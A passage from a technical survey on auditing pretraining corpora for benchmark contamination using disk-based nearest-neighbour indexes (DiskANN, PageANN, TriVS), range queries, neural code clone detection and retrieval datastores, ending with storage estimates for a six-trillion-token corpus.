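| D | 3.1 | C (3.0), E (5.0) | D, C, E |
| E | 4.8 | A (6.0), D (2.5) | D, C, E |

At the end, the program sorts the nodes it has read by exact distance. C comes first, although D had ranked ahead of it on the compressed vectors. This re-ranking needs no extra reads because the program read each node's full vector together with its neighbour list.

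Suppose B also links to a node F, which is only 1.0 from the query. The search above misses F because B drops off the list after the second read. With L = 5, B would stay on the list and the program would read it and find F, but the search would take seven reads instead of five. An auditor who wants higher recall can therefore raise L without rebuilding the index. Index construction also uses a list like this, and making that list longer gives the pruning step more candidates to choose from.

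The program fixes R when it builds the graph. A higher R gives each node more outgoing links and shortens searches, but makes every record larger.

The beam width, W, is the number of records the program requests at once. A drive can return several records in almost the same time as one, so a wider beam reduces waiting. With W = 2, the program would have read A and B together and reached F in the third round. With a wider beam, the program also reads more useless records. *Disk-Resident Graph ANN Search* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that throughput on a million image vectors roughly tripled when W rose from 1 to 4, and that most systems gained less than 15% from raising W beyond 16.

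### The first results with a billion vectors

Subramanya and colleagues tested DiskANN in 2019 on a billion image descriptors, each made up of 128 one-byte numbers. On a 16-core machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, it answered more than 5,000 queries a second, with an average delay of under 3 milliseconds. For more than 95% of queries, the single result returned was the true nearest neighbour, a measure called 1-recall@1. Developers had generally assumed that accurate search at this speed required keeping everything in memory.

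Two years later, Chen, Zhao and colleagues reported that SPANN reached 90% recall in about one millisecond with 32 gigabytes of memory. It was more than twice as fast as DiskANN at the same recall and memory, and Microsoft was already using it in Bing.

*I/O Optimizations for Graph-Based Disk-Resident Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) later compared SPANN with DiskANN on four datasets and found SPANN faster only for short vectors and low recall targets. SPANN has to read many more whole lists to raise recall. Its indexes were also 1.5 to 3.4 times larger than DiskANN's, partly because it stores copies of vectors. An auditor needs high recall on long vectors, so this comparison favours graph indexes such as DiskANN.

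### Disk indexes in 2026

Newer systems mostly try to reduce the number of reads or the time spent waiting for them. PipeANN searches a graph similar to DiskANN's but requests further records before it has finished processing the earlier ones. *Scalable Disk-Based Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with Page-Aligned Graph* (Kang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PageANN, which groups similar vectors so that each node of the graph fills one disk page and every read supplies several vectors worth checking.

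Chen, Qu and colleagues compared eight disk-based graph systems on a server with 512 gigabytes of memory and a 2-terabyte drive. Five failed to index the billion image descriptors because they ran out of memory or disk space or took too long. The table gives the memory and disk space the other three used.

| System | Memory (GB) | Disk (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| DiskANN | 26.5 | 349 |
| PipeANN | 23.0 | 318 |
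| PageANN, compressed vectors in memory | 19.4 | 212 |
| PageANN, compressed vectors on disk | 0.03 | 424 |

The last row matters most for a pretraining corpus. Even at 128 bytes each, codes for the roughly 60 billion passages in the K2 corpus would take up almost 8 terabytes of memory, more than most servers have. PageANN can store the codes of a page's neighbours on that page, so the memory it needs hardly grows with the collection. However, systems that keep the codes in memory were generally faster.

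Vector length also affects which design works best. A 4-kilobyte page holds five records with 128-number vectors, but only one with a 960-number vector. At 1,024 four-byte numbers, the vector alone fills the page, and the neighbour list has to go on another page. PageANN was the fastest system on short vectors, including the billion image descriptors, where it handled 22% more queries per second than PipeANN at 95% recall. PipeANN was fastest on vectors of 960 numbers or more, because grouping vectors by page no longer helps when a page holds only one.

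The newest design combines partitions with compressed vectors. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, describe a system called TriVS, which avoids reading anything from disk until it has narrowed the search to a short list. For a typical query on a billion image vectors, it went through these steps:

1. It selected 768 clusters using centroids in memory, and stopped after scanning about 621 because further clusters were no longer improving the results.
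2. It estimated distances to about 89,000 vectors from codes with one bit per number.
3. It re-estimated the distances to the best 1,220 or so with a second bit per number.
4. It read about 32 full vectors from disk and ranked them exactly.

At 90% recall, TriVS read 64% less data than PipeANN on average over five datasets and handled 3.4 times as many queries per second. The advantage depends on heavy load, when many queries compete for the drive. With one query at a time, TriVS was slightly slower.

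Performance figures from a system's own developers need some caution. Kang and colleagues reported that PageANN handled more than four times as many queries as PipeANN on 100 million image descriptors, but in a separate comparison, Chen, Qu and colleagues found that PageANN led by 22% to 26% on larger and smaller sets of the same kind. Settings can matter as much as a system's design. At 90% recall on another set of 100 million image vectors, PipeANN needed about 140 reads per query in Kang and colleagues' test and 54 in Chen, Lu and colleagues' test.

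All the billion-vector tests in these papers used vectors of 96 to 256 numbers. The comparison by Chen, Qu and colleagues included text embeddings with 1,536 and 3,072 numbers, but only about a million of each. So it is uncertain how well these systems would work with billions of long text embeddings.

### Why 90% recall may not be enough for an audit

Nearest-neighbour search benchmarks report recall as an average over all queries, as Simhadri, Douze and colleagues (2024) state in *Results of the Big ANN*, their report on a 2023 competition. An average of 90% for 1,000 test items could mean that the index finds nine of the ten nearest passages for every item, or that it finds all ten for 900 items and none for the other 100. The first index would probably be adequate for an audit, but the second would leave 100 items effectively unchecked.

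Mathematical guarantees are of little help here. Subramanya and colleagues show that a search would always reach its target if the program considered every vector when choosing links and had no practical limit on their number. The number of steps would then grow only logarithmically with the size of the collection. Building such a graph for a billion vectors would take far too long, so Vamana considers only the nodes it visited and keeps at most R links per node. The guarantee also applies only when the query is identical to a stored vector, so even the ideal graph might miss a paraphrase, whose vector differs from that of its test item.

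Duplicates may be easier to find than the average neighbour. A passage very close to the test item is less likely to be across a boundary from it, and a graph search that gets anywhere near the item will probably encounter the passage. This advantage shrinks for heavily reworded passages, whose vectors may be no closer to the item's than those of many unrelated texts on the same subject.

Simhadri, Douze and colleagues note that existing indexes give limited recall when queries and stored vectors come from different kinds of data, and they included a track on searching for images with text queries. Short test questions and long web passages could have a milder version of this mismatch.

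One experiment by Chen, Lu and colleagues closely resembles an audit. They used about 15,800 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, to search 100 million embeddings of Wikipedia text. TriVS reached 90% recall after reading about 25 full vectors per question, roughly as many as it needed for image queries against an image collection of the same size. It needed 113 when text queries searched for images. Searching passages with exam questions therefore does not seem unusually hard for the index, at least with that embedding model. Recall here was the share of the ten nearest passages that TriVS returned, and the researchers did not check whether any of those passages duplicated a question.

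An auditor can also search much more slowly than these benchmarks require. If each of 10,000 test items needs a search with 1,000 reads, many times more than the systems above typically need, the total is 10 million reads. A drive that can do 300,000 random reads a second could complete them in about half a minute. The auditor therefore has little reason to accept 90% recall to save time, but still has to measure recall on their own data.

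### Finding every passage within a given distance

The searches described so far return a fixed number of neighbours. An auditor cleaning a corpus would rather use a range query, a search for all vectors within a distance r of the test item.

A fixed k can miss most of the contamination when a test item has many copies. If 500 web pages quote a question word for word, their passages could fill the top 100 places, and the auditor would never see a paraphrase ranked 501st. Deleting those 100 results would leave the paraphrase and 400 of the copies in the corpus.

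*Range Retrieval with Graph-Based Indices* (Manohar, Kim and Blelloch, 2025) names duplicate detection as one of the main uses of range queries. The number of matches varies widely from query to query. In a collection of a million embedded scientific articles, 70% of queries had no match within the chosen distance, about 26% had between one and ten, and 34 out of 10,000 had more than 100. The number also grows with the collection. For one set of image vectors, the share of queries with at least one match at the same distance rose from 8% to 19% when the collection grew from 10 million to 100 million.

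An ordinary graph search cannot return more matches than its candidate list holds. Manohar and colleagues start with a short list and double its length whenever every candidate on it is within range. If a query has 300 matches and the list starts at 100, the program extends it to 200 and then 400, where it stops because the list now includes vectors outside the range. Their methods were typically 5 to 10 times faster than an ordinary search at the same accuracy. These tests kept everything in memory and used at most 100 million vectors.

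Some of the gain comes from abandoning a query early when the first few steps suggest it has no matches. An auditor might prefer to switch this off, since abandoning a query that does have matches would make a contaminated item look clean.

The usual accuracy measure for range queries divides the total number of matches found across all queries by the total number that exist. A query with many matches therefore dominates the result. Suppose one test item has 900 copies in the corpus and 100 other items have one paraphrase each. An index that found all the copies and none of the paraphrases would score 90%.

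The main test of range queries on a billion vectors from disk is still a 2021 competition. *Results of the NeurIPS'21 Challenge on Billion-Scale Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Simhadri, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports how well the entries found all matches in a set of image descriptors used to detect copied pictures. Entries in the disk category ran on machines with 64 gigabytes of memory and a 1-terabyte drive, and had to answer 1,500 queries a second. On a scale from 0 to 1, DiskANN scored 0.163, while BBANN, which combines a graph with inverted lists, scored 0.886. DiskANN had scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on four of the five datasets that asked for the ten nearest neighbours, so good top-k results do not imply good range results.

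Inverted lists probably suit range queries because reading a whole list loads many nearby vectors at once. An inverted-file index from the Faiss library scored 0.754 on the same task using compressed vectors in memory. It scored 0.979 on a much larger machine with a graphics processor and 700 gigabytes of memory.

DiskANN's low score is partly due to the speed requirement, and it would presumably find more matches with more time. DiskANN also predates the doubling method. According to Manohar and colleagues, Starling, a newer disk-based graph system, uses a similar method for range queries. The 2023 competition did not include range queries.

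Even a perfect range search needs a suitable distance. That distance may differ between test items, and it may not exist, as with Janet's ducks. An auditor could instead keep doubling k while the judge still finds duplicates near the end of the list. This would avoid choosing a distance, but the search could stop too soon if a long run of unrelated passages separated two groups of duplicates.

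## Code clone search over a billion lines on one machine

A code clone is a piece of code identical or similar to another. Companies look for clones of public code in their own software because a copy can bring in a security flaw or breach a licence. The public code is huge and fairly stable, while the company's own code is much smaller and changes all the time. An auditor likewise has one fixed corpus and a small, growing set of benchmark items to look up in it.

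Ahmed, Chochlov and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial-Scale Neural Network Clone Detection with Disk-Based Similarity Search*, built DB-SSCD, a code clone detector that keeps its embeddings on disk. They ran it on about a billion lines of C from The Stack, a public collection of source code made for training language models. They therefore indexed a substantial part of a real training corpus on one machine, although they were not looking for benchmark items.

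### Types of code clone

Researchers usually divide clones into four types. The table applies them to a Python function that adds up a list of prices in a loop.

| Type | Permitted differences | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout and comments | Add a comment |
| 2 | Also names and literal values | Rename `prices` to `costs` |
| 3 | Also added, removed or altered statements | Add a line that skips negative prices |
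| 4 | Different text that does the same job | Replace the loop with Python's built-in `sum` |

Type 1 clones correspond to exact duplicates of a test item, most Type 2 clones to near-duplicates, and Type 4 clones to semantic duplicates. For example, the recursive list-flattening function that Spiesberger and colleagues found is a Type 4 clone of MBPP's solution. Type 3 clones fit these categories less neatly because a small edit can change what the code does. A clone that skips negative prices might be a wrong answer to the original exercise.

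BigCloneBench, the standard test for clone detectors, subdivides Types 3 and 4 by textual similarity. After removing differences in layout, names and values, it calculates what share of each function's lines and tokens also occurs in the other function, and uses the lowest figure. For example, if two functions of 20 and 25 lines have 18 lines in common, the shares are 90% and 72%, so their similarity by lines is 72%. The bands are very strong Type 3 (at least 90%), strong Type 3 (70% to 90%), moderate Type 3 (50% to 70%), and a combined band of weak Type 3 and Type 4 (below 50%).

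### Detectors that compare tokens

Clone detectors could search very large codebases before they used embeddings. *SourcererCC* (Sajnani, Saini and colleagues, 2015) treats each function as an unordered collection of tokens. It reports two functions as clones if the number of tokens they share is at least 70% of the total in the larger function.

To avoid comparing every pair, the program sorts each function's tokens from rarest to most common. If two functions have t tokens each and share at least i of them, their first t − i + 1 tokens must include a shared one. For example, two functions of five tokens that share four must have a token in common among their first two. The program therefore indexes only those first tokens. Its index for 250 million lines of Java took up 1.2 gigabytes.

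SourcererCC compared all 4.7 million functions of ten lines or more with one another in four and a half days on a workstation with 12 gigabytes of memory, and found 146 million clone pairs. A contamination audit would take much less time because it would look up only a few thousand test items instead of comparing the whole corpus with itself.

In *SAGA* (2020), Li, Wu and colleagues searched a billion lines of code within 11 hours by building suffix arrays on a graphics card. Their program replaces all names and constants with placeholders, so renaming a variable doesn't hide a clone. It then finds shared runs of at least 20 tokens and joins neighbouring runs if the gap between them is short enough. With the settings they used for most tests, runs of 30 and 25 tokens separated by a gap of 10 would count as one clone.

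Both methods need the two pieces of code to share many tokens. They can find an edited copy, but they will rarely match a loop that adds up numbers with an equivalent call to `sum`.

### How DB-SSCD compares functions

A neural network can learn to classify two functions as clones even when their text differs, but running it on every pair is impractical. *Using a Nearest-Neighbour, BERT-Based Approach for Scalable Clone Detection* (Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) estimates that checking every pair of the roughly 300,000 functions in a reduced version of BigCloneBench would require 45 billion comparisons, which would take more than 520,000 days at one second each.

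Chochlov and colleagues instead had a network compute one embedding per function and searched for nearest neighbours in memory. Their system, SSCD, uses CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters that Microsoft researchers trained on code and its documentation. They trained CodeBERT further on 433,000 pairs of Java functions, so that clones would get similar embeddings and other pairs dissimilar ones. The model produces a vector for each token, and SSCD averages these into one vector of 768 numbers.

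DB-SSCD moves the search to disk. It works as follows:

1. A parser splits the source files into functions.
2. The program computes a hash of each function, a short code that is the same for identical text, and keeps one representative of each identical group.
3. The tuned CodeBERT model computes an embedding for each remaining function.
4. Either Faiss, using inverted lists, or Milvus, a vector database that uses DiskANN's graph, builds an index on disk.
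5. For each query function, the program retrieves the nearest neighbours and ranks the resulting pairs by similarity.

### The billion-line test

The C code from The Stack contained 18.2 million functions. Ahmed and colleagues give its size as 1.06 billion lines in one place and 1.16 billion in another. The embeddings took up 52 gigabytes, and the researchers limited memory to 16 gigabytes to make the search use the disk. Computing the embeddings took 25 hours, or about 200 functions a second. The table compares the two indexes.

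| | Faiss | Milvus with DiskANN |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build the index | 189 minutes | 646 minutes |
| Time for 10,000 queries | 276 seconds | 135 seconds |
| Disk space | 53 GB | 250 GB |

DiskANN answered queries twice as fast as Faiss, but its index took 457 minutes longer to build. It saved 141 seconds per 10,000 queries, so it would save time overall only after nearly two million queries. Most benchmarks have a few thousand items at most, so an auditor could reasonably choose Faiss if its index recall was as good.

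The 250 gigabytes are also more than DiskANN's design seems to require. A vector of 768 four-byte numbers and its list of neighbours fit in one 4-kilobyte page, so 18.2 million records should take about 75 gigabytes. Milvus presumably stores extra copies or working files.

Embedding took more than twice as long as building the slower index. It was also the longest step when SSCD ran on all 320 million lines of BigCloneBench with five graphics cards. That run took just under three hours: 51 minutes for parsing, 93 for embedding, 3 for building the index and 26 for searching.

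When the whole index fits in memory, searching from disk is about half as fast as searching in memory. This slowdown is a minor drawback if the search would otherwise need a larger machine.

### Recall by type of clone

The disk version finds almost exactly the same clones in BigCloneBench as the memory version. The table shows the percentage of known clones that SSCD, SourcererCC and SAGA found, as reported by Chochlov and colleagues. They ran SSCD and SourcererCC on the full 320 million lines and took SAGA's figures from its developers.

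| Clone class | SSCD | SourcererCC | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| Type 2 | 97 | 94 | 100 |
| Very strong Type 3 | 96 | 52 | 95 |
| Strong Type 3 | 80 | 52 | 60 |
| Moderate Type 3 | 27 | 2 | 10 |
| Weak Type 3 and Type 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All the embedding versions, on disk and in memory, found 26% to 28% of the moderate clones and 1% of the weakest class. *Nearest-neighbor, BERT-based, scalable clone detection*, the journal version of the SSCD study, likewise finds SAGA slightly better on Types 1 and 2 and much worse on Types 3 and 4.

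SourcererCC's figures may be too low. Sajnani and colleagues measured 100% for Type 1 and 93% for very strong Type 3 on a subset of about 10 million lines. Chochlov and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the full codebase. However, SourcererCC accepts every pair above a fixed threshold, so adding code should not make it lose clones. Chochlov and colleagues also saw some parsing warnings during the run, and these or different settings could explain part of the difference.

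On the reduced benchmark of 13 million lines, SSCD's recall with an approximate index was within one percentage point of its recall when comparing every vector exactly, in every class. The missed clones must therefore be due to the embedding or to the rules for accepting a match, rather than to approximate search. SSCD accepted a pair only if its cosine similarity was at least 0.95, and returned at most 100 matches per function.

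Tests on industrial code show how much such rules matter. Experts at the company that worked with Chochlov and colleagues prepared two small collections, one with 80 known clone pairs in C and the other with 100 in C++. The table compares a permissive search with a strict one that also ignored functions shorter than six lines.

| Setting | C recall | C precision | C++ recall | C++ precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
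| Ten matches per function, no threshold | 86% | 2.3% | 89% | 0.35% |
| One match per function, threshold 0.95 | 61% | 84% | 80% | 89% |

The strict setting suits programmers who have to inspect every match themselves. An auditor can use the permissive setting and have an LLM judge check the matches. With 1,000 test items and ten matches each, the judge would check only 10,000 pairs.

### What the BigCloneBench labels measure

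Many of the pairs in that class are not duplicates, so the 1% figure is not strong evidence that embeddings cannot find semantic duplicates. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, trace the problem to how BigCloneBench's creators built the dataset. They chose 43 common tasks, such as copying a file, and searched Java projects for functions that might perform them. Human judges then accepted each function that performed the task, even as a minor part of what it did. A program labelled every pair of functions accepted for the same task as clones, and nobody checked the pairs.

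One accepted function for "Copy File" uploads a file to a server, so the dataset pairs it with thousands of functions that do something quite different. One function accepted for "Transpose a Matrix" calculates distances between points and another generates a random graph, but neither transposes anything.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined 406 pairs from the weakest class, which makes up about 95% of the labelled clones. They counted a pair as correct if both functions had the same main purpose. They estimate that 93.9% of the pairs are wrong (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 96.2%). Counting every pair on which they initially disagreed as correct lowers the estimate to 84.4%.

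A perfect detector would therefore find only about 6% of the labelled pairs in this class. If all the pairs SSCD found were real clones, it found about a sixth of the real ones, which is poor but much better than 1%.

The limit of 100 matches per function lowers the figure further. "Copy File" alone has 3,090 accepted or example functions, which form 4.77 million pairs, more than half of the dataset. With 100 matches per function, the search can find at most 309,000 of these pairs, or 6.5%, however good the embedding is. Chochlov and colleagues found that recall rose substantially when they raised the limit from 10 to 100, and again at 250.

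Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul did not assess the labels for Types 1 to 3, so the 26% to 28% for moderate clones is better evidence of a real weakness. That figure could even be too high, because SSCD's model was trained on pairs that also came from BigCloneBench.

### Newer embedding models

CodeBERT dates from 2020, and newer models seem to be much better at recognising code that does the same job. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tested seven recent models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen clone pair gets a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair of unrelated functions. The models scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on six datasets designed to test functional similarity, but only 0.73 to 0.81 on BigCloneBench, which is consistent with its labels being unreliable.

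A high AUC does not guarantee good search results in a large corpus. An AUC of 0.999 means that, on average, 0.1% of unrelated pairs score higher than a real clone pair. Among 18.2 million functions, 0.1% is about 18,000, so a clone's average rank would be far outside the top 100. Most clones may rank much higher, since a few very difficult pairs can dominate the average, but AUC does not measure this.

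The same experiment gives another reason not to rely on a fixed threshold. One model's best similarity threshold was 0.26 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. Similarity scores also fall in different ranges for different models, so SSCD's 0.95 has no particular meaning for any model but its own.

The industrial partner has since tried other models in a search that closely resembles an audit. In *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection*, Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) searched for clones between 13 million lines of the company's private code and 300 million lines of public code. An expert on the company's systems checked the matches. CodeT5+, a model with 110 million parameters, found 552 real clones with 39.7% precision, about twice that of CodeBERT. Combining the results of two models raised precision to 46.9%. The researchers could not measure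 recall because the total number of clones is unknown.

CodeT5+ had given mixed results on the public datasets, so benchmark rankings predicted performance on the company's code poorly. An auditor should probably test several embedding models on a sample of the corpus before embedding all of it.

### Removing copies and ranking matches across queries

DB-SSCD removes identical functions, which keeps verbatim copies from filling the top-k. If a popular function has 500 copies, DB-SSCD replaces them with one representative, so an edited version moves up from 501st place to second. The auditor can keep a list of where the copies occur to delete them all later. Embedding one function instead of 500 also saves computation.

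Hashing removes only exact repeats. If a variable has a different name in each of the 500 copies, the copies all get different hashes and still fill the list. Hashing would also be less effective on prose cut into 256-word passages. When 500 web pages quote the same question, the text around it differs, so the passages get different hashes. An auditor could instead hash individual sentences or paragraphs, or remove exact copies of the question by string matching before looking for paraphrases.

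The other useful feature, which the developers call Global Top-K, limits the total number of matches. The program merges the matches for all queries into one list, sorts them by similarity and keeps the best K. In their 2025 comparison of models on BigCloneBench, Chochlov and colleagues allowed 100 matches for each of 306,290 functions, up to 30.6 million in total, and kept the best 3 million.

An auditor could use this to decide which pairs the judge should read. Suppose the judge can read four pairs, and two test items have these matches:

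| Test item | Similarities of its matches |
|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 |
| B | 0.90, 0.72 |

Taking the best two matches for each item would include B's match at 0.72 and omit A's match at 0.95. Ranking all matches together would select all three of A's matches and only the best of B's. Global ranking helps when some items have many duplicates and others have none.

A global ranking works less well if the same similarity score means different things for different items. With a cut-off of 0.85, for example, the German translation of Janet's question, which scored 0.75, would never reach the judge, and an item whose only duplicates were translations would appear clean. An auditor could guard against this by giving the judge a few matches for every item and using the global ranking to choose the rest.

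### Where code differs from a pretraining corpus

A function is a natural unit for comparing code. It has a clear beginning and end, it usually does one job, and a parser can extract it. Solutions to coding benchmarks are also often single functions, so a query and a matching passage have a similar form. Web pages and books have no equivalent unit, and splitting them at arbitrary points can separate a question from its answer.

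Even in code, relevant material can be a small part of a function. Li, Wu and colleagues searched for matching segments within functions across 85,202 Java projects and found 1.23 million groups of Type 3 clones containing 28 million lines. In their comparison on a smaller sample, SourcererCC missed segments that covered only a small part of a long function. A search that uses one embedding per function could miss such segments for the same reason.

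SSCD also reads only the first 128 tokens of each function. Reading 512 tokens increased recall by about one percentage point on the company's C++ code and not at all on its C code, but took three to five times as long. Most benchmark solutions fit within 128 tokens, but a benchmark question on a web page could easily come after that point.

DB-SSCD compares code only with code. It would not match the English description of an MBPP exercise to a web page that rewords it, and its model was not trained to judge whether two paragraphs of prose pose the same problem. An auditor would need a different embedding model for questions written in prose.

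Because The Stack has no clone labels, Ahmed and colleagues could measure time, memory and disk space at a billion lines, but not how many clones the search found or missed. The best available evidence on the effect of scale comes from running SSCD in memory. When Chochlov and colleagues went from 13 million lines of BigCloneBench to 320 million, recall for strong, moderate and weak clones fell by about one percentage point each. The additional code evidently pushed few clones out of the top 100, partly because the 0.95 threshold had already excluded most of the difficult ones. Without that threshold, a search might lose more clones as the corpus grows, because unrelated functions could push heavily edited clones out of the top 100.

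## Vector indexes over pretraining-scale text and the cost of an audit

Ahmed and colleagues indexed a billion lines of C as 18.2 million vectors. A pretraining corpus produces billions of vectors, and several teams have already indexed text on that scale for retrieval, in which a program finds passages relevant to a question and a language model reads them before answering. None of these teams reports an audit for contamination, but we can use their measurements to estimate the resources an audit would need.

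### Indexes built for retrieval

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *InstructRetro*, came closest to indexing a complete pretraining corpus. To let a model look up similar text during training, they indexed its training corpus of 1.2 trillion English tokens, except for 1% held out for validation. They cut the text into 19 billion passages of 64 tokens and embedded each one with BERT, a text encoder from 2018. They grouped the vectors into 4.2 million lists and kept compressed copies in less than a terabyte of memory.

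The search settings were chosen by querying the index with 10,000 passages from the corpus and checking whether each passage appeared among the 2,000 nearest neighbours returned for it.

| Lists probed | Effort spent choosing the lists | Time per query | Passages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 16 | 2.5 ms | 88% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 4 ms | 93% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 6 ms | 96% |
| 65,536 | 256 | 21 ms | 100% |

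They chose the second setting because they needed to look up neighbours for 100 billion tokens of training text. An auditor who copied that choice could miss about 7% of verbatim copies, even though the query and the stored passage have identical vectors. At least some of these misses happen because the program picks the wrong lists, since the first two rows differ only in how carefully it picks them. The slowest setting avoids the problem and would still process 10,000 test items in three and a half minutes.

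In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) used exact rather than approximate search. Their collection, MassiveDS, contains 1.4 trillion tokens in passages of up to 256 words. Contriever, a small encoder with 177 million parameters, embeds the passages, and the search program compares each query with every vector. The vectors take up 12.4 terabytes. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) report in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* that a search takes minutes unless all the vectors are in memory.

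Lyu and colleagues built CompactDS, a smaller collection of 1.9 billion passages that one server can search in under a second. The program first retrieves up to 1,000 candidates from an inverted-file index of compressed Contriever vectors, which takes up 456 gigabytes of memory. It then ranks the candidates by their full vectors from GritLM-7B, a much larger encoder, and can either read those vectors from disk or recompute them.

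Most of the benefit of re-ranking comes from using a larger encoder, GritLM, since re-ranking with Contriever's own full vectors barely changed the results. One GPQA question asks for the ratio of hydrogen atoms in the second excited state in the atmosphere of Sirius. The compressed index alone returned a passage about Sirius's temperature and wavelengths that never mentions hydrogen. Re-ranking with GritLM instead returned a worked problem about hydrogen atoms in the first excited state, which might well count as a semantic duplicate under the broad definition that Spiesberger and colleagues use.

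The compressed index loses some neighbours. On two of the twelve sources in CompactDS, it returned 82% and 80% of the ten passages truly nearest to each GPQA question. Fetching 1,000 candidates would recover any that compression had pushed out of the top ten, but not those in lists that the program never opened. Lyu and colleagues did not measure how many passages were missing for each reason.

In *DS SERVE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same collection into a DiskANN index. The full vectors take up 5 terabytes, but the server needs only about 200 gigabytes of memory. A search takes around 0.2 seconds, and the system handles more than 200 queries a second, so 10,000 test items would take less than a minute. On the project page, they give the index alone a limit of 10,000 queries a second and attribute the rest of the time to embedding the query and network traffic. They also found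 the DiskANN index 2.3 times as fast end to end as the compressed inverted file, and more accurate.

Accuracy here means how well a language model answers questions when given the retrieved passages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.8% on MMLU-Pro without retrieval, 47.5% with it, and 49.4% when GritLM re-ranked the results. The retrieved passages improved the model's answers, but a passage can do that without being a duplicate, and the paper does not report index recall. Liu and colleagues suggest using the system for decontamination but leave it to others to try.

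Unlike *DS SERVE*, *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) reports recall. It used DiskANN to index 87 million popular English web pages and, separately, a snapshot of more than 180 million pages from FineWeb, a public training corpus. Each collection was split into shards of at most 25 million pages. On questions from Bing's search logs, the index returned 89% of the 100 nearest pages when it used the shortest candidate list and 94% when the list was five times as long. The vectors had 1,024 numbers each, so these results are evidence that DiskANN can handle high-dimensional text embeddings, at least in shards of this size. The index is less useful as a model for an audit because each vector represents a whole page instead of a short passage.

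Microsoft runs the largest of these indexes, which Bing uses for web search. *DistributedANN* (Adams, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a single DiskANN graph of 50 billion vectors spread over more than a thousand machines. The index answers a typical query in 26 milliseconds and can handle more than 100,000 queries a second. Recall is 90.8% for the five nearest vectors but only 71.9% for the 200 nearest, so a search for the nearest 200 misses 56 of them on average. Search engines mostly need the first few results, but an auditor looking for paraphrases also needs the lower-ranked ones and would have to allow more reads per query.

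The system also uses far more disk space than its vectors alone. Each vector has 384 one-byte numbers, but its record takes up about 5.7 kilobytes because it also contains compressed copies of up to 72 neighbouring vectors. Like PageANN, the system stores these copies on disk so that it doesn't have to keep the whole collection's compressed vectors in memory.

### Why an existing datastore is a poor place to audit

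An auditor could query CompactDS directly, since it is public, searchable and made from the same kinds of text as a pretraining corpus, but it covers only a fraction of the web. Lyu and colleagues cut Common Crawl from 894 billion words to 172 billion by keeping only a small curated subset and pages that a classifier had rated as highly educational. The auditor would miss any test question on a discarded page, although a developer with looser filters might have trained on that page. The loss of test questions could be smaller than the 81% reduction in words suggests, since pages with exam questions probably score well on educational value, but nobody has checked.

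CompactDS also lacks many of the copies that an auditor would find most easily, because Lyu and colleagues removed any paragraph whose 13-gram Jaccard similarity to one of their evaluation questions was above 70%. Their benchmarks include MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH, a set of competition problems. Finding few verbatim copies of these benchmarks in CompactDS would therefore be only weak evidence that the original web pages contained few.

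For MassiveDS, Shao and colleagues used a threshold of 80% and applied the test only to the 1,000 passages retrieved for each question. This takes much less computation than cleaning the whole collection first and gives the same final results, provided enough passages remain. It also leaves the collection intact, so an auditor could retrieve the same passages and count those the filter would have removed.

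Both thresholds are lenient because, as with MinHash, a question that fills only part of a longer text has a low Jaccard similarity to it. A 256-word passage that contains Janet's question word for word shares 38 of its 244 13-word runs with the question, so the similarity is 0.16 and the MassiveDS rule would keep the passage. The CompactDS rule works on paragraphs, so it would catch the question if it had its own paragraph. Neither rule would catch the reworded version with the "morning meal".

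Shao and colleagues encountered this leniency when they measured how well models predict text. Near-identical documents were passing their first rule, so they had to add a second, which removes passages that share a run of 32 words with the target.

In an appendix to the CompactDS paper, Lyu and colleagues compare accuracy with retrieval from eight of their sources before and after removing the matching paragraphs. Accuracy fell slightly on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and AGI Eval, a collection of school and admissions exams. It rose slightly on GPQA and substantially on MATH. They suspect that repeated text in the retrieved passages had disrupted the model's step-by-step reasoning on GPQA and MATH. The small drops suggest either that there were few usable verbatim copies or that the decontamination rule left many of them in place.

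The effect was clearer with live web search. Using Google, Lyu and colleagues removed every paragraph that shared a 13-gram with the question and blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmark datasets. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on MMLU, 3.6 on MMLU-Pro and 1.4 on GPQA. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate text that happened to share a phrase with the question, but the researchers also note that these benchmarks often appear in search results.

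### How much space six trillion tokens need

An auditor checking a particular model for contamination has to embed that model's own corpus. Nobody has published the cost of doing so for a full modern corpus. The figures below are therefore estimates for a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Olmo 3's main pretraining mix. They are based on the measurements above and a few stated assumptions.

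Cut into passages of 256 tokens, the corpus gives

6 × 10¹² / 256 ≈ 23 billion vectors.

With 768 four-byte numbers each, as Contriever produces, they take up

23.4 × 10⁹ × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 72 terabytes.

MassiveDS's size of 12.4 terabytes is consistent with this arithmetic after adjusting for its longer passages. At roughly 350 tokens per 256-word passage, 1.4 trillion tokens make about 4 billion vectors, which take up 12.3 terabytes. Other choices change the total considerably.

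| Passage length | Numbers per vector | Bytes per number | Vectors | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 768 | 4 | 94 billion | 288 TB |
| 256 tokens | 4,096 | 2 | 23 billion | 192 TB |
| 256 tokens | 768 | 4 | 23 billion | 72 TB |
| 256 tokens | 768 | 1 | 23 billion | 18 TB |

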